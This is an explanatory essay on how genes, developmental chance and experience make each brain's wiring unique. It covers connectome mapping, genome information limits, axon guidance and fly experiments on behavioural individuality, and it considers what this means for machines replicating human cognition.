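# Human individuality in brain wiring, and whether it makes human cognition hard to replicate

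## Wiring diagrams of the brain and what it means to replicate cognition

The nerve cells of the human brain pass signals to one another through contacts, and the pattern of those contacts differs from person to person, even between identical twins. These differences might make human thought hard for a machine to reproduce, since its builders would have to choose whose brain to copy and find a way to obtain its wiring. But a machine may not need to copy anyone's brain to think well. Both points can be right, because "reproducing human thought" may mean matching what people can do, matching the way people in general think, imitating one individual, or preserving that individual's mind, and individuality affects each of these goals differently.

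### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals on branching fibres, called dendrites, and sends its own signal out along another branched fibre, the axon. Neurons pass signals to one another at contacts called synapses. At most synapses in the human brain, an electrical pulse arriving along the axon releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and shifts the voltage of the receiving cell. An excitatory synapse makes that cell more likely to fire a pulse of its own, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes the whole network as a relay from the senses to the muscles, in which many neurons have thousands of partners.

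Synapses also differ in strength, which is the size of the effect one pulse has on the receiving cell. In the simplest models, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its synapse, adds the results, and fires when the sum passes a threshold. Two brains with identical contacts but different synaptic strengths would therefore respond differently to the same input. One neuron may also form several synapses onto another. Researchers who map wiring treat these as a single connection and usually estimate its strength by counting them. The count is a convenient approximation, but ten weak synapses may have less effect than two strong ones.

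The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, places about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet. The total is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men between 50 and 71, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. The standard deviation was 8.1 billion. With only four brains, the 95% margin of error on the average is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other total count Goriely could find used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and averaged 67 billion. Goriely considered age, sex, brain weight and an unnoticed laboratory error as explanations for the gap, but found none of them convincing. On these data, the average could be as low as 61 billion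 or as high as 99 billion.

Synapses are even harder to count, and common estimates for the whole brain run from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The lower number comes from a standard textbook cited in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024), which also lists other estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. The higher number appears in *The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005), which gives 10¹⁵ connections, apparently meaning synapses. The textbook number is probably too low, because published estimates for the cortex alone exceed it. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, gives 150 trillion. Another BioNumbers entry gives 360 trillion, but includes a note that the per-neuron average used for this estimate does not appear in the paper cited for it. Researchers also can't simply count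 the synapses in a piece of cortex and multiply up, because density varies by region. *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions* reports an 8.3-fold difference between the densest region and the sparsest.

### Connectomes at two scales

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Sporns and colleagues proposed the word in 2005 for a map of the human brain, which they described as a table. Each element of the brain gets a row as a sender and a column as a receiver, and the entry a(i, j) is 1 if element i connects to element j, and 0 if someone has confirmed that it does not. Further data, such as the connection's strength and whether it excites or inhibits, go into the entries that hold a 1.

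The definition leaves open what an element is. It can be a single neuron, in which case the entries stand for synapses, or a whole brain region, in which case they stand for thick bundles of axons. (There is also a scale in between, of local groups of 80 to 100 neurons, but no method can yet record all such groups in one brain.)

Axons and synapses are too fine for an ordinary light microscope, so researchers map them mainly with electron microscopy. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest human sample, about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team stained the tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into 5,019 slices, each some 34 nanometres thick. An electron microscope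 with 61 beams photographed every slice. Software then aligned the pictures into a stack, followed each cell from slice to slice and marked the synapses. The data take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) and cover about 57,000 cells, roughly a third of them neurons, and about 150 million synapses. Most of the connections onto any one neuron were weak, but rare ones had as many as 50 synapses.

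Such software makes mistakes. It breaks one cell into pieces or fuses two cells into one, and the 104 neurons that people checked by hand needed around 760 corrections each. The synapse count is also less certain than it looks. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports densities of 410 million per cubic millimetre in one area of human cortex and 490 million in a layer of another, which lies in the same fold of the brain as the epilepsy patient's sample. These densities are about three times what Shapson-Coe and colleagues found in that sample, and their correction for missed and false synapses changes their total too little to explain the difference.

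Even a perfect reconstruction would show only dead tissue at one moment. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy captures little about which neurotransmitters and receptors a synapse uses, or which ion channels (the pores that govern how readily a cell fires) sit in a neuron's membrane. Those molecules help set a synapse's strength. Jain and Lichtman add that neuromodulators are missing too. These are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can change how a whole circuit behaves while its wiring looks the same. Researchers also have to record neural activity separately, in the living animal, and as of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any species.

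Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about three hundred neurons, since 1986. But Jain and Lichtman concede that biologists have still not managed to combine what they know of its genes, development, wiring and behaviour into a single account.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can scan a living person's whole brain in one session, but at low resolution. Diffusion MRI tracks water, which diffuses more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, and software uses this difference to infer the paths of the larger bundles. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. When activity in two regions rises and falls together, researchers call this functional connectivity. It is a correlation, and the two regions may have no axons running directly between them.

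A scan with a resolution of one millimetre gives a single reading for each cubic millimetre, a volume that held 150 million synapses in Shapson-Coe and colleagues' sample. It cannot pick out individual neurons or their pulses. Diffusion MRI does not show which way a bundle of nerve fibres carries signals, and it has trouble where bundles cross. Sporns and colleagues expected a first human map at this scale to have at most 100,000 elements and ten million connections, a hundred-millionth of the number of connections they gave for the scale of synapses.

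They still preferred the coarse scale, and only partly because mapping the fine one wasn't feasible. They argued that tracing every synapse might be unnecessary, since nobody had shown that altering a single synapse has large effects, while a great deal of evidence tied cognition to the joint activity of large populations of neurons. If so, much of the fine wiring that distinguishes one person from another could be irrelevant to how either of them thinks. But a brain may tolerate a change in any one synapse and still depend on the pattern that billions of them form together.

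Nobody has yet mapped a complete human connectome at the scale of synapses. The cubic millimetre from the epilepsy patient is about one-millionth of a brain. The largest complete brain map of any animal, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts it at over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. That is fewer synapses than in the cubic millimetre of human cortex. The same article states that mapping a whole human brain is not yet possible. Even with AI to trace the cells, the fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same labour per neuron, a human brain would take more than 20 million years. Better software keeps reducing the labour,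 so this figure illustrates the current scale of the task and is not a forecast.

### Four targets for a machine

Whether the missing wiring diagram matters depends on what the machine is supposed to match. Marta, an invented example, runs a pharmacy in Porto.

A machine has human-level ability if it solves the problems Marta solves at least as well as she does, regardless of how it reaches the answers. These problems include recognizing that two prescriptions will interact badly and working out why the till is forty euros short.

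Replicating typical human cognition is a different task, because the machine must also make the mistakes people make. Given a long list to remember, it should forget the middle before the beginning or the end. It should fall for the usual optical illusions. It need not resemble Marta in particular, but since people differ, a good model of them has to match the variation among them as well as the average.

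To reproduce a particular person's behaviour, the machine has to answer as Marta would. If her brother asks for another loan, for example, it has to turn him down in the tone she would use. It succeeds to the extent that its answers match the ones she would give, including to questions nobody has asked her yet.

Reproducing a particular person's mind, such as Marta's, means building a machine that has her memories and inner organisation and reaches her answers through the same processes. It would refuse to lend the money, as she would, because it remembered what happened the last time.

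Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a person's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the inner workings of the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may well capture the writer's style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a machine with the writer's mind would either find the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than the brain behind it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

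A limit on copying Marta's mind need not prevent someone from matching her ability. Her colleague Rui has different wiring and different memories but catches the same dangerous prescriptions, so the skill does not require Marta's particular wiring. A pocket calculator, which has no neurons, adds up the day's takings faster than either of them. Rebuilding Marta's mind would require facts about her brain that no scan of a living person can supply, any of which might turn out to be a part of her, but building a machine to check prescriptions would not require those facts.

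This argument is limited, because the differences between Marta's and Rui's brains cannot show that a machine could do without everything the two brains have in common. Perhaps some skill depends on a feature that all human brains share and machines lack. That objection would need its own evidence, since the fact that people differ does not support it. An obstacle to copying Marta's behaviour, however, is also an obstacle to copying her mind, because a machine that could not even answer as she would could hardly have her mind.

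How hard it would be to recover Marta's wiring depends partly on what shaped it. Her genes set rules for the growth of her brain, and these rules differ somewhat between people with different genes. Developmental noise, which is chance variation in growth that comes from neither genetic nor environmental differences, affects how the rules play out. It is a likely reason why genetically identical mice in standardised laboratories still show the stable differences in anxiety, exploration and sociability that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Her neurons and synapses also change with experience throughout her life, a capacity known as plasticity. If genes alone determined her wiring, a laboratory could in principle read the instructions for it from a drop of blood. But a blood sample would not show the effects of chance, and only fragments of her experience are recorded outside her head.

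## How genes build a brain without listing its connections

Marta's genome, the DNA she inherited from her parents, is far too small to contain a list of her brain's connections. Instead, it contains rules of growth that affect what kinds of neurons form, where their axons go and which other neurons they connect to.

### The information budget

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters. Choosing one letter out of four takes two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The sequence in *The complete sequence of a human genome* has 3.055 billion letters without the Y chromosome, which brings the total to about 3.1 billion. A genome therefore holds at most 6.2 billion bits, roughly the contents of a compact disc. (People have two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little.)

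Suppose someone listed every synapse in Marta's brain, sorted by sending neuron. Each entry would need only the receiving neuron's address and the synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 36.32 bits, as Nowinski calculates, because 2^36.32 is about 86 billion.

Recording a synapse's strength takes about five more bits. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) bases this figure on pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. In each pair, one axon had formed both synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size would show how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size, which is closely related to its strength. Across 17 pairs, the typical variation within a pair was only about 8%. Synapses as a whole spanned a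 60-fold range of sizes, which leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range for mammals, 1.9 to 3.4 bits. Using the lower range would hardly change the total, because the address takes up most of each entry.

Listing 100 trillion synapses at 41 bits each would take 4.1 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 660,000 times what the genome can hold. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives a similar total, 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, by counting only the addresses. The real gap is probably wider, because 100 trillion is a low estimate of the number of synapses and much of the genome may carry no instructions. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) discusses an estimate that natural selection has preserved at least 11.6% of human DNA over the evolution of mammals. If only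 that share carried instructions, the list would be nearly six million times too long, and the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has more than enough room to list the worm's neural connections. It can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A complete table of the possible connections among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, or a few times that if it includes their strengths.

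A plain list of connections gives only an upper bound on the information in a brain's wiring, because regular wiring can be described much more briefly. Zador gives the example of a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. That rule describes the wiring of a thousand neurons or a trillion. Real brains are less regular, but they have patterns too. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 neurons of a fruit fly's brain into 8,453 types. A table pairing every neuron with every other has 17 billion entries, while a table pairing the types has 71 million. The article suggests that describing the wiring by type, and leaving out most of the weak connections, would shrink the description by orders of magnitude, though it would lose whatever the weak connections do.

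Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far the description of an artificial network's connections can be compressed while still producing a working network. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, and a second, much smaller network to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one returned the strength of the connection between them. With a genome 322 times smaller than the list of connections, the rebuilt network identified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for the original. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it identified 79%. Accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the rebuilt connections, so their arrangement mattered.

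The network was probably much larger than digit reading requires, which makes it easy to compress. It also only had to perform well, without matching the original's individual connections. Rules that compact might likewise give a brain Marta's abilities without her wiring.

*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* concludes from this gap that the brain must be many orders of magnitude simpler than a full list of its connections suggests, because nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. This would be right if the genome were the only input, but chance and experience are inputs too, and an adult brain may hold a great deal of information from both. *Lost in translation* argues almost the reverse, that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone because the genome is too small to specify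 it. The genome's size doesn't prove that either, since a short rule can produce an enormous structure identically every time, as the grid rule does. But the genome is too small to contain a separate instruction for each synapse. Any detail of Marta's wiring that her growth rules leave open must therefore come from chance or experience, and only measurements of real brains can show how much that is.

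### From dividing cells to working circuits

Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that DNA directly encodes how strongly molecules bind to one another. Some of these molecules are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down, which leads cells with the same genome to use different genes. Mitchell and Cheney reject the common comparison of the genome to a blueprint because the genome doesn't have a separate part for each part of the body, the way a blueprint does for each part of a building.

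Neurons get their identities as the cells of the embryo divide. Each new cell inherits a pattern of active genes from its parent and may alter it. Related cells tend to lie near each other, so the pattern changes gradually across the tissue. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that axons later use these gradients as a network of roads. If so, the process that makes the neurons also lays out the routes between them, and the genome doesn't have to encode a separate map.

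A new neuron puts out several branches, one of which becomes its axon. At the axon's tip is a growth cone, a mobile structure with receptors for chemical cues in the surrounding tissue that attract or repel it. In the 1990s, biologists identified four major families of these cues, the netrins, slits, semaphorins and ephrins. *Expanding ligand-receptor interaction networks for axon guidance* (Zhu, Jaworski and Meijers, 2025) describes how later screens found many more pairs of molecules that bind to each other. The same cue can attract or repel, depending on the receptor and on conditions inside the growth cone. Netrin-1 attracts growth cones through a receptor called DCC and repels them through receptors of the Unc5 family. *Slit-Robo signaling supports motor neuron avoidance of the spinal cord midline* notes that a change in the level of the small signalling molecule cAMP can turn attraction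 into repulsion. A modest set of molecules can therefore steer many kinds of axon.

Once an axon arrives, it meets many possible partners, and proteins on the cells' surfaces help determine which it connects to. In the fruit fly, about 50 types of smell-sensing neuron connect one-to-one with about 50 types of partner neuron. Duan, Okuwa and colleagues (2026) found that each type makes a specific combination of proteins from two families (*Beat- and Side-family cell-surface molecules are expressed combinatorially in the partner neurons*). Combinations allow a few proteins to label many types of neuron, because ten proteins that are each either present or absent would give 1,024 different labels.

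In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed such a combination in a type of neuron that detects a male pheromone and normally discourages males from courting other males. To redirect these neurons' axons to a new partner, a type of neuron that promotes courtship, they altered the levels of five surface proteins. They raised two to increase repulsion from the usual partner, lowered one to reduce repulsion from the new partner, and lowered two more to make attraction to the new partner stronger than attraction to the old one. Nearly all the axons switched. The pheromone now excited the courtship-promoting neurons, and the altered males courted other males far more often.

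Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, wrote matching rules of this kind as a formula, W = X O Xᵀ, where W is the table of all the connection strengths in an artificial network. The table X gives the activity of each gene in each neuron, O gives how strongly the products of any two genes promote or oppose a connection, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. To find the strength of one connection, a computer takes every pair of genes, one from the sending neuron and one from the receiving neuron, multiplies their activities by the entry for that pair in O, and adds up the results.

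The formula alone saved little, since a small digit-reading network still needed 90% as many adjustable numbers as an ordinary one to match its accuracy. The large savings came when gene activity varied smoothly across a sheet of neurons, as it does in an embryo. Three numbers then described a gene's activity over the whole sheet, however many neurons it held. With these gradients, a larger network read over 80% of digits correctly using about 1/4,000 as many adjustable numbers as usual.

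Growing brains also make more connections than they keep. According to *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement*, neural activity and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) stabilise some of the early synapses and axon branches and eliminate others. Similarly, each smell-sensing axon in the fly puts out several temporary branches and keeps mainly those that touch the right partner. The axon doesn't need the partner's coordinates, as long as one branch reaches it. But chance may partly determine which branch gets there, and this is one way developmental noise can enter the wiring.

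Molecular cues leave many errors at the finest scale, as *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* explains, and neural activity then corrects them. Much of the early activity is spontaneous, meaning neurons fire without sensory input. A neuron that starts with a mixture of inputs strengthens some and loses others until it responds to a particular set. Each stage thus builds on the result of the last, which is partly why the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that no shortcut can replace the process of growth.

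### A wiring equation

Nobody can follow all these steps in a living child. Researchers can, however, test whether a simple rule of growth produces networks that resemble the ones in brain scans. Akarca, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *A generative network model of neurodevelopmental diversity in structural brain organization*, did this with an equation for the probability that two brain regions, i and j, will be the next to connect:

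P(i, j) ∝ D(i, j)^η × K(i, j)^γ

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". D is the straight-line distance between the regions and stands for the material and energy a connection needs, since a long bundle of axons takes more of both than a short one. The exponent η (eta) sets how much distance matters. When it is negative, distant regions are less likely to connect. K is the value of the connection to the network, which depends on the connections that already exist, and γ (gamma) sets how much this value matters. Under the "matching" rule, one of several ways to define K, it is the degree to which two regions already connect to the same other regions.

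Suppose a region can connect either to a neighbour 20 millimetres away with a matching value of 0.1 or to a region 40 millimetres away with a matching value of 0.4. If η is −1 and γ is 1, the products are 0.1/20 and 0.4/40, so the distant region is twice as likely to get the connection. If η is −2, the two are equally likely. Each new connection also changes the matching values, which changes the odds for every later connection.

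Akarca and colleagues had diffusion MRI scans of 270 children, who were nearly ten years old on average. For each child they reduced the scan to a map of 68 cortical regions, in which any two regions were either connected or not. The simulated networks all started from 25 connections that every child shared and added one connection at a time until they had as many as the child's own. The team tried 13 rules for K, with 10,000 combinations of η and γ for each. They scored a simulated network by comparing it with the child's on four features:

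- the number of connections each region has
- how often a region's partners also connect to each other
- how many of the shortest routes through the network pass through a region
- the lengths of the connections

For each of the four features, the researchers measured how far apart the two networks' distributions were. They took the largest difference as the score, so a lower score meant the networks were more alike. Rules based on shared partners did best, especially the matching rule, and distance alone did worse. The successful values of η and γ lay in a narrow range, but small differences within that range still produced different networks. The matching rule also worked in a second group of 140 children from ordinary schools, which matters because most of the first group had been referred to a clinic for difficulties with learning, attention or memory.

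The model fits less well region by region. When the team averaged over all the children, regions with many connections in the scans tended to have many in the simulations (a correlation of 0.52). But the model could not predict which regions had partners that were connected to each other (a correlation of about zero). Because these are averages, they show that the model captures part of the layout the children had in common, but not that it reproduces any one child's map. It could hardly do so from η and γ alone, because it adds connections at random according to their probabilities, so two runs with the same values give different networks.

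The two numbers, η and γ, were weakly related to the children's cognitive test scores. Their best combination correlated at 0.19 with a combination of scores on nine tests, almost as high as the 0.21 for measures taken directly from the brain maps. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences in scores, and it may overstate the link because the method picks the combinations that fit these same children best.

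The model also doesn't show how the children's brains grew. It doesn't represent the timing of development, and its makers compared only the finished networks with scans. It also treats all connections as equally strong. *Generative Models for Network Neuroscience* (2017) describes a similar model at the scale of neurons that comes closer to testing growth. By balancing the resources wiring uses against its value, that model reproduced an abrupt change in the ratio of connections to neurons as *C. elegans* develops.

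### How genetic differences change the wiring

People's genomes differ in millions of places. Most of these differences, called variants, have little effect by themselves. A variant may change how strongly a regulatory protein binds to a stretch of DNA, so that a neuron makes slightly more or less of some receptor. Its axon might then grow a little faster, or turn only where a cue is slightly more concentrated. In the invented example above, changing η from −1 to −1.1 would lower the odds in favour of the distant region from 2:1 to about 1.9:1. Many such shifts together can make one person's network differ noticeably from another's. Twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people comes from genetic differences.

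Akarca and colleagues suggest that an existing theory, the omnigenic model, may apply here. In it, a few core genes affect a trait directly, while many more peripheral genes affect it by altering the activity of the core ones. Each peripheral gene has a small effect, but together they have a larger effect than the core genes. The genetic evidence Akarca and colleagues offer for this is indirect. They compared the simulated networks with gene activity in the brains of six deceased adults and found that genes for synaptic signalling were especially active in the regions with the most valuable connections in the model. This correlation across brain regions doesn't show which gene variants the children carried.

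Surveys of whole genomes have linked variants to schizophrenia, autism and other conditions, and *Exosomes*, a review, reports that some of the genes implicated help guide axons. But these links do not show which connections a variant changes. The fly experiment shows small effects on wiring more directly. Before Lyu and colleagues combined their changes, they raised or lowered one surface protein at a time. Six of these eight changes sent some axons to the new partner, but only a few, presumably because the remaining proteins still favoured the old one. These changes were deliberate and fairly drastic, so a natural variant that slightly alters the level of one such protein would probably do less.

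But changing the amount of just one protein can have a large effect. When the team raised the level of a protein called Ten-m, most of the axons left their usual partner, although they did not go to the intended new one.

In people, large effects on wiring usually come from rare variants that disable a protein or stop it from binding to its partner. Zhu and colleagues describe one case involving collagen XXV, a protein in cell membranes. In mice, motor axons need it to bind to two receptors, PTPδ and PTPσ, to grow through a muscle and connect to it. This binding is disrupted in some forms of congenital cranial dysinnervation disorder. People with these disorders are born with faulty nerve connections to the muscles of the eyes or face, and some cannot move their eyes normally. Almost everyone else's nerves follow this route successfully, so the fault explains little about why healthy people's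 brains differ.

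## How chance in development makes genetically identical animals differ

Animals with the same genome, raised in nearly the same conditions, still grow different brains. *What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) reviews experiments from the 1970s on genetically identical grasshoppers. Genes largely determined how many large neurons served the insects' three small extra eyes (usually 17) and whether those neurons formed synapses with a given target cell, but not how many synapses they formed. The neurons' cell bodies could lie several hundred micrometres out of place, although their axons followed the same paths to within about 20 micrometres.

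Klaus Gärtner found large unexplained differences in mammals too. He split eight-cell embryos in half and put each half into a different surrogate mother. Genes and shared environment did not explain 70–80% of the variation in body weight. Developmental noise accounts for at most that much, because the unexplained share also includes the effects of any differences in conditions that Gärtner missed.

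### Where chance enters

Chance begins with the molecules that turn genes on. A cell may have only a few copies of a given molecule, and small numbers fluctuate proportionally more than large ones. If a cell makes each copy independently and averages 10,000 copies, the number typically differs from the average by about √10,000, or 100, which is 1%. With an average of ten copies, it typically differs by about three, which is 30%.

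At a given moment, a cell may also be using only one of its two copies of a gene. The review *Monoallelic Gene Expression* describes a study of 269 cells from early mouse embryos, in which cells used only one copy of 12–24% of the genes outside the sex chromosomes. Closely related cells differed in which copy they used, and the imbalance disappeared when the researchers pooled an embryo's cells. This noise mostly averages out, so it affects the whole animal only if something makes it permanent or amplifies it.

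Axon growth also involves chance. The tip of a growing axon repeatedly extends and retracts thin protrusions called filopodia. *Filopodial dynamics and growth cone stabilization in Drosophila visual circuit development* reports that in one type of light-sensing neuron in the fly, over 90% of filopodia moved fast and at random. The axons still normally settled early in the right layer of the brain, but without an adhesion protein called N-cadherin, their tips jumped between right and wrong layers. Random movement therefore need not produce random wiring, provided that something holds the axon in place once it reaches the right layer.

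Cells also acquire mutations. These are genetic differences, but they do not come from a parent, so identical twins can differ in them. Leao and colleagues give a rate of about three mutations per division in the embryo's first three divisions and about one per division after that. A neuron no longer divides, but it gathers about 2,000 mutations over a lifetime, or roughly one for every three million letters of its DNA. Most probably change nothing. A mutation in an early embryo can end up in much of the brain, while one in a mature neuron stays in that neuron. Some mutations cause malformations of the cortex, but whether mutations contribute much to ordinary differences in wiring is an open question.

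### How early accidents become lasting differences

Competition between neighbouring cells can turn a tiny difference into a permanent one. Suppose two neighbouring neurons start out nearly alike. Each has a receptor called Notch on its surface, and a protein called Delta that activates Notch on its neighbours. A cell makes less Delta when its Notch is active. If one neuron happens to have slightly more Delta, it activates the other's Notch more, so the other makes less Delta and activates the first neuron's Notch less. This feedback soon turns a difference of a few molecules into two distinct states, with Notch off in the first neuron and on in the other.

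This happens in the dorsal cluster neurons of the fly's visual system. Each neuron sends an axon to the opposite side of the brain, where it ends in one of two visual areas, the lobula or the more distant medulla. Andriatsilavo, Barata and colleagues (2025, *Sequential and independent probabilistic events regulate differential axon targeting during development*) filmed the axons as they grew and found that two successive chance events determine where they end.

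The first event is the competition through Notch. According to Paris Brain Institute's *The stochastic aspect of brain development*, Notch flickers on and off for a while before it settles. Neurons in which it stays on connect to the lobula. Neurons in which it stays off can connect to either the lobula or the medulla, depending on the second event. In some of them, stiff protein rods called microtubules build up and stabilise the axon, which then connects to the medulla. The rest pull back and connect to the lobula. Nobody can predict which neurons will connect to which region, and the number that reach the medulla differs from fly to fly.

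Cell division also preserves accidents. Early in development, each cell of a female mammal shuts down one of its two X chromosomes at random, and all its descendants shut down the same one. This produces the patches on a calico cat. If the shutdown happens when there are 25 cells, the share that keeps the mother's X active typically differs from 50% by ten percentage points (0.5/√25). With 10,000 cells, it typically differs by half a point. An earlier shutdown involves fewer cells, so it makes the adult animals differ more.

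Differences in behaviour can also grow. Leao and colleagues cite the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces by cloning. Its young differ in behaviour on their first day of life and diverge further over the next ten weeks, though experience may cause some of this divergence.

### Flies that walk straight and flies that weave

Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, tested whether chance variation in the dorsal cluster neurons affects a fly's behavior. Among 103 flies, the number of these neurons ranged from 22 to 68, and the number with axons in the medulla ranged from 6 to 23. The left and right medulla of the same fly often received different numbers of axons. Differences in genes or rearing conditions can't easily explain this, since both halves of a brain have the same genome and developed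 in the same place. A genome can specify a difference between left and right, but that difference should then be much the same in every fly.

The team put one fly at a time on a platform surrounded by water, with a black stripe beyond the water on either side. The fly could not reach the stripes, so it walked back and forth between them. Some flies kept to a narrow, straight path and others weaved. The team scored each fly by how far it strayed from the narrowest possible path, and the scores were stable. When they tested the same flies on three days, with a day's rest between tests, scores from different days correlated at 0.74 to 0.77. Four-week-old flies were also consistent.

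They then compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 features of the neurons' anatomy. Flies with more unequal wiring in their two medullas walked straighter. The correlation between asymmetry and straying was −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation in straying. A search through 1,332 pairs of measures is bound to turn up some impressive correlations by luck, but in 103 flies luck would almost never produce one this strong. No anatomical measure could have accounted for much more than 75% of the variation, because a fly's scores on different days agreed only that well.

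To test whether the asymmetry steers the fly, the team silenced the neurons with a toxin. The flies still approached the stripes, though more often from the edges of the platform, and the correlation fell to −0.002. The researchers also picked the 20 flies out of 79 that strayed most and blocked one eye to make the visual input lopsided. These flies then walked straighter. Animals chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average on a second test anyway, but that cannot explain why the whole group of 79 improved too. Inducing asymmetry in the dorsal cluster neurons themselves also improved orientation.

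From 47 male and 37 female flies, the researchers mated the three pairs that walked straightest and, separately, the three pairs that strayed most. The two sets of offspring walked equally straight on average, and each showed the same range of behaviour as the parents' generation, so a fly's parentage did not predict where in the range it would fall. Twenty generations of inbreeding did not narrow the range either. A breeding test with three pairs per group and a single generation could miss a weak genetic influence, and genes do affect the average, since one inbred strain strayed far more than another.

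Modeling how flies in general orient themselves would require knowing the rule that links asymmetry to walking and how asymmetries vary across the population, while modeling one particular fly would require examining its neurons or recording its walking. Bassem Hassan, whose laboratory did this work, expects the same to hold for people. According to the Paris Brain Institute, his reason is that most animals have Notch and the protein that forms microtubules. That makes the idea plausible but doesn't indicate how much of Marta's wiring arose this way.

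### A preference between two smells

Dorsal cluster neurons differ visibly in where their axons go. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) looked for subtler differences among isogenic flies reared under the same conditions. Each fly walked in a narrow tunnel with a different unpleasant smell at either end, 3-octanol or 4-methylcyclohexanol, while a camera recorded which it preferred. The team then held the fly's head still under a microscope, exposed the fly to 12 odours and measured calcium, which rises in active neurons.

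Each type of smell-sensing neuron connects to projection neurons in its own small ball of synapses, called a glomerulus. The team recorded from five of the 50 or so glomeruli. Activity in the sensory neurons did not predict a fly's preference (R² = 0.03 in 35 flies, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for). Activity in the projection neurons predicted it better, with an R² of 0.15 in the 47 flies used to build the prediction, 0.31 in 22 others tested several weeks later, and 0.20 overall. Much of that predictive power came from the balance between two glomeruli, DM2 and DC2. Flies that responded relatively strongly in DM2 tended to prefer 4-methylcyclohexanol.

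The smells a fly encountered during the test might have altered its brain activity, which would make the prediction circular. To check, the researchers gave 27 other flies the same sequences of smells without letting them choose between smells. These flies' brain activity did not predict which sequence they had received (R² = 0.02). Correcting for measurement noise raised the estimated link between activity and preference to 0.46, but the 90% interval ran from 0.06 to 0.90, so the link could be very weak or very strong.

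The individual differences appeared between the sensory neurons and their partners, so the team measured the synapses there for the density of Bruchpilot, a protein found where the sensory neurons release neurotransmitter. This density predicted preference only weakly (R² = 0.088 in 53 flies). In the 31 flies not used to build the prediction, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

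A simulation of 3,062 neurons, with connections taken from a synapse-scale connectome of a fly, gave more support. After tuning the model to behave like the real circuit, the researchers created thousands of simulated flies that differed in various ways. In one version, they drew each fly's sensory neurons at random from those in the connectome, so a fly might get one neuron twice and another not at all. This reproduced a pattern they had seen in living flies, in which a whole glomerulus responds more strongly or more weakly to every odour.

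Applying the same sampling to the neurons that link the glomeruli reproduced the pattern much less well, and randomly timing the sensory pulses did not reproduce it. Varying synapse density from one glomerulus to the next did reproduce it, but that was almost inevitable because the change acts on whole glomeruli.

The differences in these flies' preferences therefore probably arise at the synapse between sensory and projection neurons. But the simulated flies differed less than real ones, and the team did not alter the synapse in a living fly to see whether its preference changed, as Linneweber and colleagues did with asymmetry. The original cause of the differences is also uncertain. Churgin and colleagues mention the random motion of molecules and small differences in conditions, such as how full the food container was.

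### Armadillo quadruplets

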